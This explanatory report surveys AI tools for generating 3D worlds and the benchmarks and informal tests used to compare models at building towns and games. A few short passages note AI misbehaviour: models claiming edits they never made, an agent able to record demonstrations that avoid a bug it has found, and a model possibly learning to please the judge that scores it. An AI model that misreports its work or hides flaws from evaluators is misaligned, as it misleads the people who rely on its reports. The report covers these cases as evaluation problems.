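World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) argues that this kind of model is a poor foundation for most work. The essay compares using one to asking a language model to sort a million numbers directly instead of having it write and run a short sorting program. The program can be checked, saved and reused, and so can a stored village. Two players can visit the same village because both computers draw it from the same data. World Labs sells stored scenes, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds for anything that several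 people must edit or share.

Eight months later, World Labs released its own frame-by-frame demo. *Frameboy* (2026) describes a fast version of Atlas that streams up to 15 frames a second to a browser. The model works from a fixed set of pictures with known camera positions, so it retains the village more reliably than it would from recent frames alone. World Labs acknowledges that the model needs a powerful cloud server and costs more than drawing a stored scene on the user's own computer.

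### Meshes, blocks and city plans

Like WorldClaw, Meta's WorldGen aims to produce a world of textured meshes that a game engine can load. Meta's *Research Update* describes four stages, which for a medieval village would go roughly like this.

In the planning stage, a program arranges plain boxes where the houses, walls and well will stand, and maps the ground between them that a character could walk on. An image model then paints a picture of the whole village over the boxes. In the reconstruction stage, another model turns that picture into a single rough mesh. The map of walkable ground guides this step, so that the streets stay open even where a roof partly hides them in the picture.

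WorldGen's third stage cuts the mesh into parts, such as separate houses and trees. The last stage gives each part a sharper picture, a finer shape and a better texture. WorldClaw instead cuts the objects out of the picture first, then builds each one separately. WorldGen should have fewer problems with floating houses, because it reconstructs the houses and the ground together. But if the third stage cuts in the wrong place, part of a wall may stay behind when somebody moves the house.

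Meta says WorldGen can make worlds up to 50 by 50 metres, whereas methods that build outward from one viewpoint lose quality within three to five metres of it. That is enough for a village square, but the illustrative canyon, at 2,000 by 1,000 metres, would need 800 areas of that size. Part of the limit probably comes from WorldGen's use of a single picture. If the picture were 2,000 pixels wide, each metre of a 50-metre village would get 40 pixels, but each metre of a 500-metre town would get only four, too few to show a door clearly. Meta plans larger worlds, but developers can't use WorldGen yet.

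SynCity builds a world in square blocks, so the user can keep extending it beyond what fits in one picture. A language model writes a description of each block, and an image model draws the block from above at an angle, with its finished neighbours in view so that roads can continue from one to the next. A 3D generator then turns the drawing into a block, and the system blends the edges. But each drawing reflects little of the world beyond the neighbouring blocks, so a river that enters on one side may never reach the sea. Tencent's comparison also found visible mismatches between blocks.

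MajutsuCity first turns the user's text into two maps of the whole city, one showing roads, buildings and open ground and the other giving the height of the buildings. It then generates the buildings and surface materials and places them according to the layout map. Because the buildings stay separate, a language agent can later replace or move one on request. WorldClaw's layout map does a similar job, except that WorldClaw uses it to shape hills and valleys. MajutsuCity's map is more useful for a city on level ground.

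### Worlds written entirely as code

A coding agent can build a village without any image or 3D generator. It might write Python for Blender, as WorldClaw's agents do for the terrain, or JavaScript for Three.js, a free library that draws 3D scenes in a web browser. The agent first sets up a camera, a light and the ground. It then writes a function that makes a house from simple shapes, such as a box for the walls and a prism for the roof, and calls it as often as the village needs:

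```js
const n = 12;                          // number of houses
for (let i = 0; i < n; i++) {
  const angle = 2 * Math.PI * i / n;
  const house = makeHouse(6, 4);       // 6 m wide, walls 4 m high
  house.position.set(30 * Math.cos(angle), 0, 30 * Math.sin(angle));
  house.lookAt(0, 0, 0);               // face the village green
  scene.add(house);
}
```

This puts twelve houses in a ring around a green, each 30 metres from the centre. The agent runs the program, looks at a screenshot or an error message, and makes corrections. In Three.js it can also add keyboard controls and rules, so the village is playable as soon as the page loads. Blender has better tools for materials and for exporting to a game engine, but the player can't walk around the village until it is in the engine.

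Editing is easy because every decision is still in the program's text. Changing the number of houses from 12 to 20 adds eight and spaces them all evenly. Changing the wall height from 4 to 6 raises every wall. Edits can still go wrong. With 40 houses, neighbours would be placed less than five metres apart and overlap, and the program would draw them anyway unless the agent had written a check.

The shapes are often simple because the model has to describe each one in instructions. A box needs only three numbers, but a carved figurehead with 300,000 points would need 900,000, which is impractical for a language model to write out. The model has to use a formula or combine simple shapes instead, which works for a timber house but much less well for a gnarled oak or a face. Stronger models can write longer and cleverer programs, as the pelican from Claude Fable 5.2 shows, and a program can also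 load generated meshes for the difficult objects.

### Image-blaster

World Labs' *IMAGE-BLASTER* describes an open-source toolkit for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that combines several of these methods to turn one picture into a 3D scene. Readers can try it now, and its code and instructions for the agent are on GitHub.

Suppose the picture shows the village square with a cart and some barrels. The agent identifies the objects that should move and uses Hunyuan3D to turn each into a mesh. An image model, either Google's Nano Banana or OpenAI's GPT Image, removes those objects from the picture and fills in the cobbles behind them. Marble turns the empty square into splats, and a sound generator from ElevenLabs adds background noise and the thud of a barrel. The user can then arrange the pieces and export them to Unity, Unreal or Three.js.

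WorldClaw paints objects into a picture of empty ground, while image-blaster takes them out of a picture that already has them. Image-blaster's scene is therefore part meshes and part splats. The barrels can roll because they are separate meshes, but the blacksmith's house remains part of the splats unless the agent picked it out as an object. Splats alone don't give the barrels a surface to land on, so the floor needs a collider mesh like those that Marble exports.

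The toolkit is free, but most of the models it uses are not. A user needs Claude Code and access to Marble and to fal, a service that runs other companies' models for a fee. Testing one picture before planning a project around the toolkit would be sensible. The toolkit lists Marble 1.1, but World Labs now directs developers to Atlas. Beier (2026), in *Image Blaster turns images into Splats*, recommends the toolkit for quick prototypes and for planning film shots. A scene made from one picture is unlikely to be useful for much more than that.

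### A village for three different jobs

The figures in this table are the makers' own.

| Method | What the user receives | Makers' figures | Can the user move one house? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Splats, a mesh or video | Up to one minute of video at 1440p | Only as a plain block in Chisel | Public, with some free credits |
| HY-World 2.0 | Splats or a mesh | No time limit on exploring | Not without cutting it out | Free download; needs powerful hardware |
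| Genie 3 and 4 | Live video | Genie 3: 720p, 24 frames a second, consistent for minutes | No | Genie 4: eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers |
| GWM Worlds 2 | Live video with sound | 720p, 24 frames a second, no preset length | No | Research preview |
| WorldGen | Textured meshes | 50 by 50 metres | Yes, if the cut is clean | None for developers |
| Code | A program | Depends on the program | Yes | Any coding agent |
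| Image-blaster | Splats with some separate meshes | Exports to Unity, Unreal and Three.js | Only if the agent made it an object | Open source; uses paid services |

Atlas suits film backgrounds because it accepts an exact camera path, and nobody needs to rearrange the houses. A director might film two actors in a studio and want a village behind them while the camera slides one metre to the side. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a house 15 metres away should shift 100 pixels across the picture, and a hill 150 metres away only 10. If they shift by the wrong amounts, the actors seem to glide over the street.

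The director could ask for video or for splats. Video at 1440p has fewer than half the pixels of a 4K film frame, but that may be enough for a slightly out-of-focus background. A splat scene uses half of the free credits, but the crew can render it at higher resolution and try as many camera moves as they like. Video is better if the shot needs smoke from the chimneys, because the splats don't move.

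**An editable game level.** A small studio wants a hillside village where players can burn down any house. Every house has to be a separate object, which rules out live video and makes splats a poor choice. WorldClaw and WorldGen would be natural candidates, but the studio can't get either. The practical option is to have a coding agent write the terrain and house placement in Blender, and to generate the detailed objects with Hunyuan3D.

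If the village needs 20 different objects, the free allowance of five a day covers them in four days, and the program can place each one many times. The studio still has to prepare the objects for the engine by adding collision shapes and making doors open. Before the agent writes any code, the studio could use Atlas to make a few pictures of the village so that everyone agrees on the style.

A designer wants a quick interactive prototype to find out by evening whether sneaking past the village's guards is fun. Genie 4 would probably produce the most convincing streets, and the designer could be walking through them within minutes. But the game depends on a rule, such as guards noticing anyone within eight metres, and a video model offers no reliable way to set that distance. Genie 3 was also weak at handling several characters at once, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie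 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

Three.js is the better choice here. The rule takes one line of code, and the designer can change eight metres to six and play again at once. Grey boxes will do for the houses, because the test is about the guards. If the designer wanted to find out whether the village feels frightening at night, Genie 4 would be a better and faster way to do it.

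## Testing AI models by the cities and worlds they build

A model can write a Three.js world from a single prompt, and the result opens in any browser, so people also use these worlds to compare models. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, gives each model the same prompt, asking for a procedurally generated 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD that "should look beautiful and allow me to have some control over it". He described the test in *Sign of the future*, an April 2026 article about GPT-5.5 in One Useful Thing, and put the towns in a gallery where readers can try them.

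### Why a town makes a useful test

Mollick explains that it has become hard to show quickly how a new model differs from the last one, because older tests such as counting the letters in a word are now trivial. Building a town is harder because it takes several abilities at once. The model has to plan which buildings belong to which period, write a long program that runs without crashing, and put the docks at the water's edge and turn the houses towards the street. It also needs some taste to choose details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the roofs. People who have never written code can still judge the result, because they will notice mistakes such as a road that ends in the sea.

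The same mixture makes failures hard to interpret. If the docks stand on a hill, the cause may be bad planning or a single wrong minus sign. Attractive visuals can also hide faults. A sunset over animated water may impress people even if the time slider does nothing.

### Harbours, traffic and raccoons

Mollick's models ranged from OpenAI's o3, then a year old, to GPT-5.5 Pro. Only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the others generated new buildings to replace the old ones. A viewer can see the difference only by moving through the centuries and checking whether the old streets and walls still affect where people build. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The gallery later grew to 20 models, according to a post by Mollick quoted in PulseAugur's *AI Benchmark Tests 3D Simulation Generation of Evolving Harbor Town*.

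City traffic is another popular subject. Blockchain.News' *Claude Fable 5 outcodes Opus 4.8 in Three.js test* (2026) describes a contest that a user called God of Prompt posted on X in June. Each model had one attempt at building a city with traffic lights, day and night, and a slider for the number of cars. Traffic is a good addition because some of it is clearly right or wrong, such as whether cars stop at red lights. The article credits Fable 5 with better queues and traffic lights, and Opus 4.8 with better buildings and lighting. One attempt each is not enough to tell whether either model would do the same again.

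A third test, which AInauten's *Show HN* reposted, had nine models build three Three.js worlds each. Its creator wanted to compare Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and added some cheap models to show the range. Three worlds make a better test than one, because a model may be good at islands and bad at streets. But AInauten warns that a polished showcase from a single creator is weak evidence.

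Testers may judge a generated game differently after playing it for longer. Willison (2026), in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, had the model build a 3D browser game about thieving raccoons from one prompt. Fable 5 generated textures with GPT-Image-2, played the game in an automated browser and fixed two bugs, one of which blocked the button for the next level. The game had a coherent style and guards with torches, but Willison found it too easy and often boring, because a player who has collected everything can only wait for dawn. Two days later, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a much better game from the same prompt. In the first game, the player's two crewmates just stood beside a dumpster, but in this one the player has to rescue them from a museum.

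### Single objects: 3DCodeBench

Formal benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule instead of a single prompt. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests a small part of world building, making one object. In the benchmark, 12 models wrote Blender programs for objects in 212 categories, from crabs to bathroom sinks, based on text or pictures. The reference objects come from Infinigen, the procedural generator of natural scenes, and the programs that generate them average 531 lines.

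The program a model writes must first run and produce a mesh, which software then compares with the reference in several ways. SigLIP-2, an image model, measures how similar the two objects look from four sides. The Chamfer distance measures how far the points on one surface are from the nearest points on the other.

On the first attempt, 69% of the programs ran. When the models saw the error message and had up to two more attempts, 97% ran. Most of the errors came from commands that had changed in Blender 5.0. Many objects that rendered still had loose or floating parts, which don't produce error messages.

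The results also show that judging models only by their successful outputs can be misleading. In one comparison of nine models working from text, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest share of first programs that ran, at 45%. Yet the objects it did produce scored highest for similarity in 3D shape. Gao and colleagues therefore also report averages that count every failed program as zero. All 12 models tested are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so current models would probably do better.

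### Building and editing: VWE-Bench

VWE-Bench, the benchmark from *VibeWorlding*, is closer to WorldClaw's task. It has 6,828 requests, of which 1,364 are for a new world and 5,464 are for changes to an existing one. Every model gets the same library of 2,616 objects and the same five tools, which find, add, rotate, move and delete objects. Most of the requests are used for training, and the published scores come from a separate set of 254.

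A precise edit has a correct answer, so a program can calculate what share of the objects the model changed correctly. For vaguer requests, such as making a scene feel more lively, a program first rejects worlds with colliding or floating objects. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether the remaining worlds are coherent and match the request. A world has to pass every check to count.

People also rated some of the results without knowing which model had made them:

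| Model | Automatic score | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| VibeWorlder-30B-A3B | 59.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.9% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.4% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% | 13.3% |

The benchmark's developers trained VibeWorlder for this task. In the human test, a result also failed if the model claimed an edit it hadn't made, which may explain part of GPT-5.5's drop. Most of the human figures are exact multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 rated results per model, so small differences in that column mean little.

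Collisions were the most common weakness. Even the better models kept their worlds free of collisions only 59% to 68% of the time. Agents also made mistakes when editing. One was asked to move a rock seven metres forward but moved it seven metres backward, leaving it 14 metres from its target. Another added a tree beside a chest, as requested, but deleted the large tree that was already there.

### Whole games: GameCraft-Bench

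*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 140 tasks in Godot, a free game engine. The agent must deliver a complete game and recordings of the key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrate it. A program launches the game and replays the recordings, and GPT-5.5 scores two frames per second against requirements the agent never saw. The games are all 2D, so the benchmark tests whether a world works and has enough in it, but not whether its 3D shapes are right.

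The score is

$$S = B\,(0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)$$

where $M$ is for the game's mechanics, $D$ for the depth of its content, $V$ for how clearly the player can see what is happening, and $A$ for its art and presentation. $B$ is 1 if the game launches and has at least one readable recording, and 0 otherwise. Content and art count for more than the basic rules because the benchmark is meant to reward finished games over prototypes.

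In June 2026, the best result was 41.46%, from Claude Opus 4.7, but that figure is already out of date. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026), a survey by a different team, lists GPT-6 Astra at 75.86%, GPT-6 Sol at 69.00% and Claude Opus 5 at 68.44%. These are average scores, not the share of games that work. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.99 for mechanics and 68.74 for content depth, so filling a world with enough to do is still harder than getting its rules to work.

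Two benchmarks from this autumn resemble the informal tests more closely. *WorldBench* uses one fixed prompt for a Three.js world made of blocks, and scores the result against a list of requirements worth 280 points. Its grader explores the world at different times of day, in different seasons and in each type of landscape. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) has 145 tasks in nine categories, from single objects to interactive worlds, and covers behaviour as well as appearance and structure.

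### The model, its tools or its supply of objects

Each of these scores measures a model together with its tools, its instructions and any ready-made objects it can use. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 24.3% on VWE-Bench, but it also built the canyon and the pirate island when it had WorldClaw's detailed instructions and its image and 3D generators. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the low score clearly wasn't the limit of what the model could build.

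More elaborate instructions don't always help. The VWE-Bench team ran GPT-5.5 with the planning and repair methods of three earlier systems, adapted to the benchmark's own tools. GPT-5.5 scored 57.3% without those methods and between 13.6% and 16.3% with them. The earlier systems might have done better with the tools they were designed for.

In tests on single objects, Gao and colleagues ran the same models with and without their makers' coding agents. With the agents, nearly all the programs ran without crashing. But when they compared only the objects that a model had managed to make both ways, the shapes were no more accurate with the agent.

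A model that misses an instruction can also appear to lack ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2.15% on GameCraft-Bench partly because it often failed to provide usable recordings, and the benchmark gives zero to any game without them, however good the game is.

Ready-made objects are easier to control, but some tests ban them. Artificial Analysis' *All MicroEvals* includes a test in which the model builds a floating island that changes through the ages. The prompt bans outside 3D models, so the AI model has to create every shape in code. Ziva's *Godot Benchmark* (2026) instead gives three AI models the same kit of objects for a 3D obstacle course. Both choices are fair, but the first tests how well a model can describe an object such as a tree in code, while the second tests how well it can put one in the right place.

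| Question | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which model builds better worlds? | The model | Tools, instructions, objects, budget |
| Do the tools and instructions help? | The tools and instructions | Model, objects, budget |
| How much does the object supply add? | The object supply | Model, tools, instructions, budget |

Tencent's comparison of six villages changed all of these at once.

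### A fair comparison of two models

Suppose somebody wants to know which of two models builds better harbour towns. A fair test could go like this:

1. Write the prompts before running either model, and don't reword them for one model afterwards. Some should be for rivers, hills or modern ports, so that one lucky style doesn't decide the result.
2. Give both models the same tools, instructions and objects, and the same limit on money or time.
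3. Run each prompt several times and keep every result, including the crashes. Choose which run to show by lot.
4. Show the two towns without names and in random order. The judges should control the camera themselves.
5. Have the judges follow a fixed route through each town, from the hilltop to the docks and behind the houses, and move the time slider from one end to the other.
6. Ask each model for one change, such as moving the lighthouse to the other side of the harbour entrance and leaving everything else alone.

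Equal budgets are hard to define when models' prices differ widely. On a leaderboard run by Arena, a site that ranks AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $33.11 per task, and Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2.17. At these prices, a tester could generate 15 towns with Gemini for the cost of one with Fable, and keep the best. Comparing one attempt from each would show which model does better regardless of price, but testers would have to spend the same amount on both to learn which is better value.

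In its test, Ziva gave Kimi K3's world 8 out of 10, Claude Fable 5's 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 6. GPT-5.6 Sol still came first overall because it finished in under ten minutes for $2.94, whereas Kimi K3 took 79 minutes. Ziva counted Fable 5's cost as $13, but the run actually cost $46 because the service that connected to the model charged for the full conversation again at every step.

The editing task is worth the extra trouble because a finished picture doesn't show whether the town can be edited. A program can list every object's position before and after the edit. If the lighthouse has moved and two houses have disappeared, the model has failed, even if the new town looks better.

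### Sixty wins out of a hundred

Suppose the first model wins 60 of 100 independent comparisons. The usual estimate of a 95% interval for its true rate of winning is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} = 0.60 \pm 0.096$$

or about 50% to 70%. If many people repeated the whole test and calculated an interval this way, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The first model is probably better, but it could be much better or hardly better at all. A more exact method gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which doesn't quite rule out a tie.

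Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons, and getting it down to five percentage points either way takes about 370. A contest with one town from each model barely narrows it.

The comparisons also have to be independent. If ten people vote on the same pair of towns, their votes mostly show which of those two towns people prefer. Suppose ten voters compare the results of ten prompts and agree on every pair. If the first model gets 60 of the 100 votes, it has won six prompts out of ten, and the same formula gives an interval of roughly 30% to 90%. A hundred prompts with one voter each would be far more informative.

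Differences at the top of leaderboards are often smaller than these intervals. On GameDevBench, a set of 333 smaller tasks in Godot, Luo, Li and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.0%, each with a margin of 4.9 points. That gap is too small to justify choosing one model over the other. Comparing their results task by task would be more sensitive, because both models faced the same easy and hard tasks.

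### A checklist for coherence

Judging which town is better depends a lot on taste. Different judges can agree on the answers to more specific questions, and a program can answer some of those questions.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Do the roads connect? | Start in the main square and count the houses that a walker can reach by road |
| Do rivers run downhill? | Measure the height of the riverbed at regular points from source to mouth |
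| Does the water stay in place? | Look for sea above the level of the streets, and boats on dry land |
| Do buildings stand on the ground? | Measure the gap or overlap under each one |
| Do objects pass through each other? | Test every neighbouring pair for collisions |
| Are the sizes plausible? | Compare doors, carts and boats with a person 1.7 metres tall |
| Do moving things obey the rules? | Watch one junction through several changes of the traffic lights |
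| Does the past leave traces? | Find an old street or wall and follow it through later centuries |
| Does the place stay the same? | Leave the square, walk around the harbour and come back |

In the river check, the height $h$ should never rise from one measured point to the next:

$$h_{i+1} \le h_i$$

A river with bed heights of 12, 9, 9.5 and 4 metres, going downstream, fails at the third point because the bed rises by half a metre. A real riverbed can also rise on the way out of a deep pool, so the height of the water's surface is a better measure if the program stores it.

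Which questions apply depends on the prompt. A floating island is a fault in a medieval port but not in a fantasy world. The checklist doesn't measure charm, so a town of identical grey boxes on a perfect grid could pass every item. The checklist works best alongside a blind vote.

The last question matters most for interactive video models. PlayWorld, a benchmark covered in the survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, rates how well these models handle changes outside the player's view. Genie 3 had the best overall score among nine models but scored only 1.81 out of 5 on these changes.

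### AI judges and chosen screenshots

People are slow and expensive judges, so many benchmarks use an AI model instead. Luo, Li and colleagues warn that language models may prefer their own outputs and can miss the same flaws as the models they grade. GPT-5.5 was both judge and contestant in GameCraft-Bench, as was Gemini 3.5 Flash in VWE-Bench. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since people ranked it higher than it ranked itself. VibeWorlder is harder to assess because its developers trained it using Gemini's verdicts as the reward, then scored it with the same judge. It may have learned what that judge scores highly as well as how to build. Its lead over Qwen3.8-Max shrank from 2.4 points with the automatic judge to half a point with people.

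AI judges can also be too generous. In a small check on games made by Kimi K2.6, GameCraft-Bench's judge gave an average score of 26.0, while people gave 22.7. For idle games, the gap was almost nine points. The judge's scores barely changed when it scored the same recordings ten times, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

An automatic judge is more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one particular town is good. On VWE-Bench, the automatic verdict matched people's verdict on 83.4% of individual results. The rankings of whole systems agreed better, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order.

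Programs are better than AI judges at checking rules. The survey reports a test on 100 agent-built games whose features people had labelled as working or broken. Programmed checks had a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, compared with 78.41% for an AI judge that watched videos. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on working and broken features, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. If 90 of 100 features work, such a judge is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

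Appearance is harder to measure automatically. Ebert (2025) argues in *3D Arena* that common automatic scores match human taste poorly, because some ignore 3D structure and others ignore visual appeal. The paper's platform collected 123,243 votes on objects that 19 models had made from pictures. Gao and colleagues, however, found that similarity to the reference pictures had a correlation of 0.964 with ratings from about 3,100 human votes across their 12 models. But those votes covered only programs that ran, and every object had a reference to compare with, which an imagined place such as a harbour town in 3000 AD does not.

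Automatic scoring is a good way to avoid relying on hand-picked screenshots, because a program can examine every result from the same positions. WorldBench also checks each verdict against the code and the pixels. GameCraft-Bench still allows selective evidence because the agent records its own demonstrations. For example, an agent that has detected a broken bridge can record a route that avoids it.

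Sending an AI player to explore freely would make that harder, but such players miss things too. Luo, Li and colleagues describe another test, on 20 games, in which AI players that used the screen and controls succeeded on 68% to 76% of the checks within ten attempts, compared with 92% for people. The AI players had most trouble with split-second timing and small buttons. If an AI player reports that a town's drawbridge doesn't open, a person should try it before lowering the town's score.
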